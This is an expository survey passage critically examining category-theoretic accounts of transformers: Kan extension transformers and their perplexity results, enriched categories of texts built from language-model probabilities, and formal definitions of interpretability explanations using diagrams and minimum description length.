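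A Kan extension uses such constructions to extend a functor to a larger category. Suppose a child was 100 cm tall at age 4 and 112 cm at age 6, and never shrank. The left Kan extension assigns age 5 the largest earlier measurement, 100 cm. The right Kan extension assigns it the smallest later one, 112 cm. Any height that fits the data lies between them. In general, a left Kan extension combines the values at objects with arrows into the new object, while a right Kan extension gives a value consistent with all those at objects the new object has arrows to.

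In his lecture slides *Kan Extension and TopoCoend Transformers*, Mahadevan tells students to interpret any sum of the form Σ w(c, t)F(c) as a colimit. In the three-token head, the values lie in three copies of ℝ². Without arrows between the copies, their colimit in the category of vector spaces is ℝ⁶, which stores the three vectors side by side. Three linear maps, one out of each copy, together determine exactly one linear map out of ℝ⁶. If the three maps multiply by 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576, the combined map gives the head's weighted sum. The colimit accounts for the addition, but it doesn't produce or explain the weights, since the same construction works with any three weights.

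The slides also describe a category with an arrow from each token to every later one. This makes the match worse, because when a diagram has a last object that all the others point to, its colimit is that object. At position 3 the colimit is the space of token 3 alone, so it doesn't mix the tokens.

A revised version of *Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026) makes the narrower claim that an update is a left Kan extension if the source features form a functor, the weights come from the arrows of the target category in a natural way, and the aggregation makes the identifications that a colimit requires. Mahadevan writes that softmax normalisation does not establish these conditions, and now calls ordinary attention "Kan-style".

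The difficulty appears when we treat the attention weights as strengths of arrows, which lie between 0 and 1 and multiply along composites. Every object then needs an identity arrow of strength 1, but position 3's weight on itself is only 0.576. Colimits in this setting also take the largest contribution instead of the sum.

### Kan Extension Transformers in training

The Kan Extension Transformer (KET) lets each position draw on pairs of neighbouring tokens as well as single tokens. Mahadevan names these sources after simplices, which in topology include points, edges and triangles. For three tokens, the sources are 1, 2, 3, (1, 2) and (2, 3). In the quadratic version, every position can attend to every source the mask allows. The incidence version needs less compute and gives each position only the pair it forms with the token before it. A related design, TopoCoend, collects information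 from the nearest neighbours in a learned space.

Mahadevan compared 12 models. His main tests used two-layer models with a stream of 256 entries and 128 tokens of context, on three standard collections of English text. The Geometric Transformer he tested adds a small convolution over neighbouring tokens to ordinary attention. When the models could use only earlier tokens, they reached these test perplexities.

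| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 124.47 | 163.92 | 232.52 |
| Geometric Transformer | 127.17 | 157.74 | 215.69 |
| Quadratic KET | 133.37 | 156.42 | 210.30 |
| Incidence KET | 137.19 | 161.12 | 213.76 |

Quadratic KET beat the transformer by about 5% on WikiText-2 and 10% on WikiText-103, but was 7% worse on Penn Treebank. The convolution alone achieved about four fifths of the gain on WikiText-2 and three quarters of that on WikiText-103, so most of the improvement doesn't require the Kan construction. Each result comes from a single training run. The models were trained on about 20 million tokens, a fifth of WikiText-103, and a longer run might change the ranking. According to Mahadevan's slides, KET models take 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

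Induction on the sequence A B C A took two heads in different layers, but in quadratic KET a single attention step could match A and return B, because the pair (A, B) is already available as a source. Perplexity can't show whether the trained models do this, but circuit analysis could. However, KET combines the two tokens of a pair with a learned function, and if that function is nonlinear, a path expansion can't split the result into one part from each token.

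Much larger gains came from a technique called predict-detach. Each position predicts its next token, turns the prediction into a vector and passes it to other positions. Training treats this vector as a constant, so no gradient flows back through it. The perplexity of quadratic KET on Penn Treebank fell from 133.37 to 31.43. For the Geometric Transformer it fell from 127.17 to 1.05, which would mean the model was almost certain of every next word.

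The models were receiving information about the tokens they had to predict. In the text "the cat sat", for example, position 1 has to predict "cat", but it can receive the prediction that position 2 made after reading "the cat". Blocking gradients does not block this forward path. Mahadevan corrected the interpretation in the revised paper, which requires every vector used at a position to depend only on tokens up to that position. The Geometric Transformer variant that satisfies this rule scored 126.50 on Penn Treebank, slightly worse than the ordinary transformer. The wiring argument for the causal mask also shows this fault, because the diagram contains a path from a later token to an earlier position.

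Mahadevan relates right Kan extensions to diffusion models, which repair corrupted data. He tested this idea on blocks of four future tokens, with 8 and 16 layers and a stream of 64 entries. When the 16-layer models predicted the block from the earlier text alone on WikiText-103, first-token perplexity was 491.12 for the transformer and 472.29 for incidence KET. When they also received the block with 5% to 50% of its tokens corrupted, perplexity fell to 5.69 and 5.74. Most of the drop comes from having at least half of the answer in the input. Mahadevan presents the right Kan account of denoising as an intuition, and says that an exact version would first have to specify the constraints.

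### Order and paraphrase

Mahadevan comes closer to interpretability with a measure called commutator energy, which compares the results of applying two operations in different orders. In the three-token head, doubling the first entry of (1, 1) and then swapping the entries gives (1, 2), while swapping first gives (2, 1). In further lecture slides, *Analysis of the Geometric Transformer*, he calls his approach "a new microscope" and attributes the success of Geometric Transformers partly to better control of this energy.

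Commutator energy depends on the trained weights, which most categorical accounts ignore. But a low value doesn't mean we understand the model better. Induction works because one head acts before another, so a useful mechanism can depend strongly on order. Mahadevan accepts that some order-sensitivity is useful and wants to limit only the destructive kind, which requires an analyst to know what the operations are for.

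The measure is useful for adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a trained model's behaviour. Mahadevan trained adapters for KET models with a penalty on the difference between the two orders. In one setting on WikiText-2, the effect of order on the model's output scores fell by a factor of 3.44, while the loss rose by 0.009. This made the result of combining the adapters more predictable, and it didn't require an explanation of what either adapter does.

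The tutorial also includes a method that adds a penalty during training when diagrams fail to commute. Mahadevan reports an eightfold speed-up over a baseline transformer in a student project on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Such a penalty can build known rules into a model, but it doesn't reveal rules that an ordinary model has learned.

In *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet*, Mahadevan (2025) wants language models to give the same next-token probabilities after paraphrases such as "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of", which they usually fail to do. He represents phrases and their probabilities in a Markov category, a monoidal category of random processes with operations for copying and deleting. The two phrases correspond to different arrows in this category, and no reversible arrow connects them. In homotopy theory, which studies when different objects count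 as the same, one can select some arrows as "weak equivalences" and add formal inverses for them, so that the objects they connect become interchangeable.

The construction requires someone to decide which phrases are equivalent, and this decision doesn't change the model's predictions. Weak equivalences must also compose, so the first and last phrases in a chain of near-paraphrases are equivalent even if their meanings differ greatly. The paper's ten sections contain constructions and theorems, and none is devoted to experiments.

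Even the Darwin example is doubtful. "Charles Darwin wrote" can continue with "to", as in "wrote to Joseph Hooker", but "Charles Darwin is the author of" can't, so a good language model should give the two phrases different next-token probabilities.

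## Relations between texts as weighted arrows

Attention weights do not meet the conditions for strengths of arrows, partly because a position's weight on itself is usually below 1. The probabilities with which a language model extends a text do meet them. In 2022, Tai-Danae Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos used such probabilities to describe a language as a category whose objects are texts. Their description uses only the probability that one text continues as another, without reference to layers or heads. It needs no grammar, unlike models that compute the meaning of a sentence from its syntax.

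### One number for each pair of texts

In an ordinary category, any two objects have a set of arrows between them, which may be empty. In a category enriched in the unit interval, they have a single number from 0 to 1 instead. Write π(y|x) for the number from x to y. Two conditions take the place of identities and composition:

π(x|x) = 1

π(y|x) · π(z|y) ≤ π(z|x)

The arrow from text x to text y has weight π(y|x), the probability that x continues as y. Suppose a model assigns "ruby" a probability of 0.02 after "red", and "ring" a probability of 0.1 after "red ruby". The arrow from "red" to "red ruby ring" then has weight 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

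The two sides are equal here because "red ruby" lies on the way from "red" to "red ruby ring". *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) gives an example where they differ. "Green" can continue as "green lantern" or as "green salad", but "green lantern" can't continue as "green salad". The product through "green lantern" is therefore zero, while the direct weight from "green" to "green salad" is nonzero.

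Taking d(x, y) = −ln π(y|x) turns the weights into distances. The two steps in the example have lengths 3.91 and 2.30, and the whole path has length 6.21. The composition law becomes the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance between two different texts is finite in at most one direction. The distance from "red ruby" back to "red" is infinite, because a model can't remove a word it has already written.

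In the 2022 version, a text has arrows to every text that contains it. Colloquium slides from the Topos Institute (2022) show "red" inside "bright red ruby" and "red hot chili peppers". But that version doesn't construct the weights from an actual language model, and most current models only predict forwards. Bradley and Vigneaux supply the weights by allowing text to be added only at the end, so that π(y|x) is a product of next-token probabilities. They also include an end-of-text marker and a maximum length. They prove that every model of this kind defines an enriched category, and that the weights of the arrows from any unfinished prompt to all its possible complete outputs add up to 1.

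### A text as a function on its continuations

The Yoneda lemma, which Abbott and Zardini used to classify rearrangements of arrays, also implies that an object's relations to all other objects determine the object up to reversible arrows. This suggests representing a text x by the function h_x that sends each text y to π(y|x). In the example, the function for "red" is 1 at "red", 0.02 at "red ruby" and 0.002 at "red ruby ring". Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos look for the meaning of a text in this function.

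These functions belong to a larger category whose objects, called copresheaves, are all functions f from texts to the unit interval for which f(x) · π(y|x) ≤ f(y). The weight of the arrow from f to g is the smallest value of the ratio g(x)/f(x) over all texts x, where ratios above 1 are replaced by 1 and texts with f(x) = 0 count as 1. For the arrow from the function for "red ruby" to the function for "red", the ratio is 0.02/1 at "red ruby" and 0.002/0.1 at "red ruby ring". Both equal 0.02, the weight of the original arrow, which runs the other way, from "red" to "red ruby".

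In general, the arrow from h_x to any copresheaf f has weight f(x), a theorem Mahadevan restates in his paper on paraphrase. This holds because, by the condition on f, the ratio f(y)/π(y|x) is always at least f(x), and it equals f(x) at y = x.

Copresheaves make logical operations possible. The "and" of two functions takes the smaller value at each text, and the "or" takes the larger. Suppose "a red ruby ring" has weight 0.0003 from "red" and 0.004 from "ruby". Then "red and ruby" has the value 0.0003 there, and "red or ruby" has 0.004. At "the red army", "red and ruby" is zero because "ruby" doesn't occur there. The combined function usually isn't the function of any single text, so the operation needs the larger category of copresheaves.

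This example uses the 2022 definition. If texts can be extended only at the end, no text extends both "red" and "ruby", so their "and" is zero everywhere. The weights that Bradley and Vigneaux compute from a language model therefore don't give a useful "and" for most pairs of texts. Bradley and Vigneaux mention that texts could be extended in both directions, but their results on magnitude depend on the simpler one-directional structure.

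Synonyms are a more serious problem. Yoneda's guarantee that h_x determines x holds here because the shortest text at which h_x is not zero is x itself, so no two texts have the same function, even if they mean the same thing. "He sat on the sofa" and "He sat on the couch" have no continuation in common when texts grow only at the end. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024), in *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models*, prove a geometric version of Yoneda's result, in which texts become special edges of a polyhedron. All distances between texts stay the same, so two synonymous sentences at infinite distance remain at infinite distance. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025), a categorical account of word embeddings, adds a separate weight for how likely it is that a writer could use two expressions interchangeably, judged from a reference text.

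The weights also fit logical entailment poorly. "Red ruby" implies redness as firmly as "red ruby ring" does, but the arrows from their functions to the function for "red" have weights 0.02 and 0.002, respectively. The longer phrase gets a lower weight because it is rarer. Under the 2022 definition, "not red" is also an extension of "red".

### Magnitude and entropy

Bradley and Vigneaux study the whole category through its magnitude, a number that generalises the count of elements in a set. To compute it, one puts the weights π(y|x) for all pairs of texts in a square matrix, inverts the matrix, and adds up the entries of the inverse. If every text were infinitely far from every other, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the magnitude would be the number of texts.

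Multiplying all distances by a positive number t raises each weight to the power t, which makes magnitude a function of t. Because texts branch like a tree, most entries of the inverse are zero, and the result is

magnitude(t) = number of possible outputs + Σ_x (1 − Σ_a p_x(a)ᵗ)

The outer sum runs over all prompts x that the model can still continue, and p_x(a) is the probability of token a after x. The term in brackets, divided by t − 1, is the Tsallis entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. The slope of the function at t = 1 is the sum, over the same prompts, of the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, the standard measure of uncertainty.

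For example, a model whose only word is "ha" and that stops after at most two words has three possible outputs: the empty text, "ha" and "ha ha". It also has two prompts, the empty text and "ha", after which it can either continue or stop. Counting prompts separately from finished outputs gives five texts.

| Probability of continuing | t = 1 | t = 2 | Very large t | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
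| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.36 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.39 |

At t = 1, magnitude counts the possible outputs, regardless of their probabilities. As t grows, it approaches the total number of texts, unless some predictions are certain. A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1, so a trained transformer and a random one with the same vocabulary and maximum length have the same magnitude at t = 1 and in the limit of large t. Only the slope and the values in between depend on training.

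Even the magnitudes for every t don't show what the model predicts. A model that continues with probability 0.1 has the same magnitudes as one that continues with probability 0.9, although the first usually outputs nothing and the second usually outputs "ha ha". The sum also gives every prompt equal importance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so the magnitude of a real model would mostly measure its uncertainty about gibberish. Bradley and Vigneaux point to a related quantity, categorical diversity, that can give likely outputs more weight. Applied to a model's complete outputs, it reduces to their Shannon entropy.

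They also express magnitude through homology, a way of extracting numerical invariants from the shape of a space. They compute the first two homology groups, which record the texts and the single-token steps between them, and conjecture that the higher groups vanish. If the conjecture holds, the homology contains the same information as the formula above. The paper consists of theorems and has no measurements on a trained model.

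### Meanings from sampled continuations

*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) measures trained models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-33B. It represents a prompt by the scores a model gives to possible continuations. The score is the inverse of perplexity, which removes the penalty on longer continuations. For example, "ruby ring" has probability 0.002 after "red", so its perplexity is √(1/0.002) ≈ 22.4 and its score is 1/22.4 ≈ 0.045.

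To compare two prompts, Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each. They score each of the 40 continuations after both prompts, then average the absolute differences between the logarithms of the two scores. If the continuation "ring" has probability 0.1 after "red ruby" and 0.08 after "crimson ruby", it contributes a difference of 0.22. If "ring" has probability 0.0001 after "red army", the difference from "red ruby" is 6.9.

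They tested this on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities only | Falcon-7B | 22.4 |
| Probability of one sentence after the other | Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
| Sampled continuations | GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Sampled continuations | Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
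| Sampled continuations | LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |
| Averaged internal vectors | ST5 encoder, 11 billion parameters | 58.0 |
| Vectors trained for comparing sentences | SimCSE-BERT | 76.3 |

So a model's continuations contain a good deal of information about similarity of meaning, far more than its next token alone. Bradley and Vigneaux cite the experiment as support for the categorical account. But Liu and colleagues score only the continuation, without the prompt, so two differently worded sentences can have similar scores. The Yoneda construction with additions at the end keeps the prompt, so "red ruby" and "crimson ruby" have no continuation in common. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 proposal that words with similar uses have similar meanings than for the Yoneda construction.

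Continuations also reflect things other than meaning. For example, "The dog ate the bone" tends to be followed by a capital letter only if it ends with a full stop. When Liu and colleagues left out the full stops they had added, the correlation with human judgements for LLaMA-13B fell from 65.3 to 58.9. When they instead appended "This sentence implies" to each sentence, it rose to 77.8. The prompted version therefore agrees better with human judgements than the unprompted one, which they call canonical.

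They also tested logical relations, using the same "and" as in the copresheaf category. When one of two sentences implied the other, LLaMA-13B identified the direction 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For pairs of words such as "puppy" and "dog", the models were 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than chance at identifying the more specific word.

The two tests use the ordering in opposite directions. For words, Liu and colleagues expect the more specific word to have the smaller function, because "animal" can replace "dog" in most sentences about a particular dog. For sentences, they expect the more specific sentence to have the larger function, because whatever follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking". "Therefore, I can't sleep" can continue either. Both expectations are plausible and do better than chance, but they rest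 on assumptions about how people use language. The ordering of functions doesn't determine which direction counts as implication.

### The same category from different networks

Any program that produces next-token probabilities defines an enriched category of texts, and Bradley and Vigneaux list simple word-count models among their examples. Attention weights don't appear in this category, and two programs with the same probabilities define the same category even if one is a transformer and the other is an enormous lookup table.

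A model that has learned induction gives a high weight to the arrow from "A B C A" to "A B C A B", and to similar arrows for other tokens. The category can therefore record that the model completes repeated sequences, but it does not represent the two heads that do this in a small transformer. A quadratic KET might need only one attention step for induction. If it had exactly the same probabilities as the transformer, the two categories would be identical, even though disabling the first layer's heads could ruin induction in one model and not in the other.

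Defenders of the approach can reply that behaviour is the right level at which to define meaning. Liu and colleagues argue that a model has no explicit representation of a sentence, since the information is spread over many layers and heads. If two prompts give the same scores to every continuation, the model's later output cannot distinguish them, so in this sense they have the same meaning for the model. Asking the model whether two sentences are similar is less reliable, because its answer may not match how it continues them. The Topos Institute slides present a similar view from linguistics, "Meaning is context change potential", in which a sentence's meaning is the difference it makes to what can follow.

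The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reject this for models trained on text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside the text. Liu and colleagues answer that intentions can leave traces in text, and a model may learn them from those traces. The correlations with human ratings show that models pick up much of what people count as similarity of meaning. They don't show whether this is meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, since the two sides define the word differently.

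The defenders are right that some internal differences don't matter. Moving the doubling from W_K to W_Q in the three-token head changes its keys and queries but not its outputs, and an account of what texts mean to the model should ignore that change. Liu and colleagues also relate their functions to automata, where ignoring the mechanism is standard. To check whether a string has an even number of a's, one program might switch between "even" and "odd" at every a, and another might count them all and divide by two at the end. Both programs have the same smallest equivalent automaton, with two states, because only evenness affects which continuations are acceptable.

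But anyone who wants to know how a program checks for evenness needs to know which of the two it is. Similarly, the enriched category can't explain why a language model gives "ring" a probability of 0.1 after "red ruby", because that probability is one of the inputs used to build the category. Liu and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say it points to rich semantic representations within the models' internal structure. Their method uses only output probabilities, so a lookup table with the same probabilities would get the same score.

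The approach can still help people who study a model's internals. Suppose a probe separates two prompts by their activations, but the model gives the same score to every continuation of both. Then the difference the probe detects has no effect on anything the model writes next. Testing twenty sampled continuations can make it plausible that all the scores match but can't establish it, because the scores might differ only on a continuation that nobody sampled.

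## When a decomposition counts as an explanation

The enriched category of texts records what a model writes but not how the model computes it. To explain the computation, an analyst has to divide the network into parts and say what each part means, and there are many ways to do both. Several groups have used category theory to define which of these decompositions and interpretations count as explanations.

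*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of sentences in a chosen formal vocabulary, or a mathematical structure in which those sentences are true. One of its examples is the rule that anything that flies and is not an animal is a plane. The explainer is a function that returns a prediction together with such a sentence. This early definition doesn't require the sentence to be related to the prediction, so a program that recognises planes and attaches an unrelated rule to every answer also produces explanations.

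### A wet floor and an attention head

Tull and colleagues interpret a compositional model by adding a collection of human-friendly terms to its diagrams and functions, along with two maps into that collection. The abstract interpretation names the wires and boxes. The concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values that a wire can carry and to the functions between them.

Their example is a small model that predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be in a given season. The season wire splits in two. One branch enters a box that determines whether the sprinkler is on, and the other enters a box that returns the rainfall. A third box computes wetness from the sprinkler state and the rainfall, and a fourth computes slipperiness from wetness.

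| Values on the wire | Name (abstract) | Meaning of the values (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| w, sp, su, a | Season | winter, spring, summer, autumn |
| 0, 1 | Sprinkler | off, on |
| real numbers | Rain | millimetres if positive, otherwise no rain |
| real numbers | Wetness | millimetres of water on the ground, dry at zero or below |
| real numbers | Slipperiness | a degree from 0 to 1, no meaning outside that range |

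The boxes have names too, such as "average rainfall" for the function from seasons to rain. Both maps may be partial, as in the last row. The number 0.5 means half a millimetre on the rain wire and a moderate degree on the slipperiness wire, so Tull and colleagues make the concrete interpretation depend on the wire as well as the value.

Models that people already regard as transparent usually have a complete interpretation of this kind. One example is a five-row scoring table for predicting new convictions after release from prison. One row adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another adds a further point for five or more, and a third subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. Each row is a box in the diagram and has an obvious meaning.

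A transformer's attention heads and internal wires start without meanings, so a table like the one above would be mostly blank in its last two columns. Analysts can fill in some entries later. For example, circuit analysis led to the abstract interpretation of an induction head, that it finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Tull and colleagues treat an interpretation as extra information, whatever its source, and conclude that interpretability depends on explicit structure, though such structure does not guarantee it.

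They also warn against reading an interpretation of a model as a claim about the world. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets. This may be true of the bank's model, but buying two pets would not make the applicant more likely to repay, even if it changed the model's decision.

### Two interpretations that must agree

The abstract and concrete interpretations must agree wherever both exist. If a box is named "average rainfall", the concrete interpretation must give the function inside it the same meaning. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the cornerstone of their definition. They point out that names chosen from the diagram alone may not fit what the parts do, while a description of behaviour alone leaves out how the model produces that behaviour.

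The condition is weaker than it sounds. If we rename the rain wire "laundry on the line", read its values as kilograms, and call the box before it "average laundry", the two interpretations still agree, because the concrete one has changed along with the names. Agreement is impossible only if two parts of the same type have the same function but different names. For the condition to test anything else, someone must first fix the concrete interpretation by a method that ignores the names, such as comparing the values on the wire with rainfall records.

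Gauderis and colleagues also omit the dependence on the wire. If their version is read literally, rain, wetness and slipperiness must share a name, because all three wires carry real numbers. Tull and colleagues' version avoids this.

### Rebuilding each part from its explanation

An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that lead to them. Gauderis and colleagues call the first kind of match behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. To secure both, and to exclude trivial labels such as "a mathematical function", they require that the explanation of each part contain enough information to rebuild it. If f is the function in a box and f* is the function rebuilt from its explanation, then

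d(f, f*) ≤ ε

must hold for every box that the explanation covers. Here d is a chosen distance between functions and ε is a tolerance. The distance can count only the inputs that occur in ordinary use, or it can include the unusual ones that researchers create when they intervene on the model.

Most of the names in the wet-floor example fail this test, because nobody can rebuild a function from words like "average rainfall". The explanation "80 mm in winter, 60 in spring, 50 in summer and 70 in autumn" would pass, because it contains the whole function. A faithful explanation of an attention head likewise has to determine, within the tolerance, what its query-key and output-value matrices do. This requirement is much stricter than agreement between names, and it depends on the trained weights.

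Gauderis and colleagues argue that rebuilding all the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the tolerance is zero, but with a positive tolerance, errors can grow from one part to the next. Suppose the first part of a model returns its input unchanged, the rebuilt version returns the input plus 0.01, and the second part multiplies by 100. Every part is within 0.01 of the original, but the model's output is off by 1. Ameisen and colleagues saw errors grow this way in a real language model. A guarantee for the whole model would also need a limit on how much each part can magnify an error.

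### Measuring explanations in bits

Faithfulness alone does not make a good explanation, because a printout of all the weights would let a reader rebuild every part exactly without explaining the network well. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also measure complexity, using minimum description length. In statistics, this principle favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. Gauderis and colleagues treat the trained network's function as the data. Because they have the network itself and need not infer it from noisy observations, they can set a required level of faithfulness and then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it.

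They give the length of an explanation as a sum of three costs:

length = wiring + functions in the boxes + interpretation of those functions

The first two make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the model and the code used to write it down. The third is the interpretation complexity, the difficulty of relating the functions to human concepts, and it varies from person to person.

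A refinement replaces the model's diagram with a finer one that computes the same function. Formally, it is a functor that sends each old box to a diagram of new boxes. It is compressive if it does not increase representation complexity. The parsimony criterion follows because the length of an explanation is the sum of representation complexity and interpretation complexity. The refined model has an explanation at least as short as the original's if the reduction in representation complexity is at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity.

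Suppose a network contains a 100 × 100 matrix W of rank 2. Then W = UV, where U is 100 × 2 and V is 2 × 100. The diagram for W has one box and two wires, and the diagram for UV has two boxes and three wires. At 16 bits for each matrix entry, box and wire, describing the network's matrix as W takes 160,048 bits, and describing it as UV takes 6,480 bits.

| Decomposition | Matrix entries | Bits for entries | Bits for wiring | Total |
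|---|---|---|---|---|
| W as one box | 10,000 | 160,000 | 48 | 160,048 |
| U, then V | 400 | 6,400 | 80 | 6,480 |

The refinement saves 153,568 bits. By the parsimony criterion, it is an improvement unless U and V are harder to interpret than W by more than that amount.

The saving depends on the values in the matrix. A randomly initialised 100 × 100 matrix almost certainly has rank 100, so two factors that reproduce it exactly would have 20,000 entries in total. Description length can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, unlike Para and the topos construction.

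Gauderis and colleagues also prove that their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description of the whole model's explanation. This holds because one can work out the model's overall function from the wiring and the parts, and then the explanation from that function and the method of interpretation. The result of each step cannot take more bits to describe than its inputs.

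But an exact refinement leaves the overall function unchanged. Since the two interpretations must agree, the explanation of the whole and its shortest description also stay the same. The refinement lowers only the upper bound on that description's length, by giving a shorter way to build the explanation from the parts. Someone studying mechanisms cares about how the parts produce the whole, but the theorem doesn't show that the network computes the function this way.

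The paper reports no experiments. Its appendices contain the proof, a classification of existing methods and one calculation. The calculation is for an illustrative linear classifier that scores two animals and two colours from 64 features. Each matrix entry takes 8 bits and each box or wire takes 16. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version in which both tasks use a shared hidden representation takes 1,824 bits. The connection from that representation to the colour scores has no effect on them, and removing it reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

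A much shorter version is possible under the same way of counting bits. After the last change, only the animal scores use the hidden representation, so one can multiply the two matrices on that path into a single matrix with 64 entries instead of 136. This removes the hidden representation and brings the total to 1,136 bits. The result is not a refinement of the diagram with the hidden representation, because any such refinement has to keep a counterpart for it. But it is a valid refinement of the single matrix, and the shortest of the four. If the trained classifier did compute a hidden representation, the shortest description would omit that step.

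### Neurons, autoencoders and parameter decomposition

Gauderis and colleagues classify interpretability methods by how closely the new decomposition has to follow the original network.

| Parts that researchers study | What has to match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons or attention heads | Everything, since the diagram stays the same | Mechanisms that cross the boundaries between parts, or lie inside one |
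| Features from sparse autoencoders or per-layer transcoders | Each original part separately | Regularities that span several parts |
| Features in attribution graphs | Only the model as a whole | Which original part is responsible |
| Components of a weight-sparse transformer | Nothing, since it is a new model | Any other model's mechanisms |

The induction mechanism illustrates the first row. It needs two heads in different layers, so an analyst who examines heads one at a time will not find one that performs induction by itself.

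A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a learned set, then rebuilds the vector from them. In a diagram, it sits on a wire and outputs an approximate copy of what the wire carries. Gauderis and colleagues classify this as piecewise substitution, because each substitute must match one part of the original. The features of a cross-layer transcoder span several blocks. Attribution graphs built from them count as refinements only because Gauderis and colleagues relax the definition in practice and require the whole model, rather than each part, to match within a tolerance.

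Under the simple description lengths used above, a sparse autoencoder is not compressive. For a stream of 512 entries and a dictionary of 16,384 features, its two matrices have about 16.8 million entries, and they replace a plain wire that takes 16 bits to describe. The autoencoder counts as compression only under a code in which sparse activations save more bits than the dictionary adds. Gauderis and colleagues allow such codes, but they don't work one out for a sparse autoencoder or calculate the resulting length.

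Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into simple pieces, aiming for only a few pieces to matter for any one input. Gauderis and colleagues cite it among the methods that have reduced representation complexity, but they don't include it in their table. If the pieces of each matrix add up to that matrix, the decomposition meets the same requirement as piecewise substitution. The rank-2 matrix UV is a simple example because it is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, each the product of one column of U and the matching row of V.

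### Equal length, different parts

The wire between U and V carries two numbers. Suppose W turns 100 sensor readings into 100 predictions, and the two numbers are millimetres of rain and millimetres of water from the sprinkler. On a day with 5 mm of rain and 3 mm from the sprinkler, the wire carries (5, 3).

Now let A be the matrix that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Replace U with UA and V with A⁻¹V. The product is still W, because

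(UA)(A⁻¹V) = UV

but the wire now carries (8, 2), the total amount of water and the difference between the two sources. The new factors have the same sizes as the old ones, so the description still costs 6,480 bits. Every invertible 2 × 2 matrix gives another pair of factors at this price, and most of them put two mixtures on the wire that have no everyday name.

The parameter count therefore shows that two numbers are enough, but not which two are meaningful, and people may disagree about that too. Someone who wants to predict a wet floor might prefer the total, while someone who pays the water bill would want the sprinkler alone. The query and key matrices of an attention head allow the same freedom. In a feedforward block, the nonlinear function between the two matrices removes most of that freedom, because mixing two neurons before the function usually gives a different result from mixing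 them afterwards.

One can save a few more bits by choosing A so that two rows of U become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves 396 entries to store. But this choice ties the two numbers to a particular pair of sensors, and up to 4,950 pairs would work equally well.

A code that uses fewer bits for zeros gives a more useful result. If rain affects only the first 50 predictions and the sprinkler only the last 50, then V has 100 non-zero entries. Rewriting the factors as their total and difference raises this to 200. The code therefore selects rain and sprinkler, which is correct here because the example was sparse in those terms. In a trained network, the sparsest factors may not correspond to anything people recognise.

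Gauderis and colleagues accept that a refinement can replace easily interpreted parts with harder ones. They also suggest that refinements could supply candidate explanations for causal abstraction, which has a uniqueness problem of its own.

### Does the shortest description suit people?

Choosing among descriptions requires an assumption about what people find easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues adopt the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that one of them, Kola Ayonrinde, made with Louis Jaburi. It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the knowledge implicit in it is not too complex.

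Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives short descriptions to models they expect people to find easy to interpret, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. In information theory, a shorter description corresponds to a higher prior probability. The code is comonotonic with interpretation if, whenever it assigns one model at least as high a probability as another, people also find that model at least as easy to interpret. In that case, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion.

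The assumption that a shorter description never means a harder interpretation is almost the same as the conclusion that shortening a description never makes interpretation harder. Checking whether a given code satisfies the assumption would require measuring how difficult people find different decompositions to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues want to avoid such measurements because these require subjective human judgement and would be hard to automate.

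The human vocabulary is also unspecified. Tull and colleagues deliberately leave it to the researcher or user, because people differ in what they find meaningful. For Gauderis and colleagues, it could include any statement a human can interpret. But the length of a function's explanation depends on the vocabulary. To a physicist, "rotate by 30 degrees" is a short explanation of a 2 × 2 matrix, while someone unfamiliar with angles would need a longer one. Until someone specifies the terms and their lengths, nobody can calculate the third part of the sum.

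Gauderis and colleagues offer several replies:

- None of their formal results assumes that explanatory optimism is true. This is correct, since the guarantee applies to any comonotonic code, whatever the reason for choosing it. It also means that the results give no evidence for the conjecture.
- If the conjecture fails for some model, so will compression, and the absence of a successful refinement will reveal the failure. This works only if the code really does rank models as people would. With a code that merely guesses at their ranking, compression could succeed and produce parts that nobody understands. A failed search also doesn't prove that there was nothing to find.
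- Readers who don't believe the conjecture can treat it as a hope. If the hope is wrong, the code will be less efficient than it could have been, but its worst-case guarantees still hold. Those guarantees are about the number of bits, however, and don't extend to what a reader understands.
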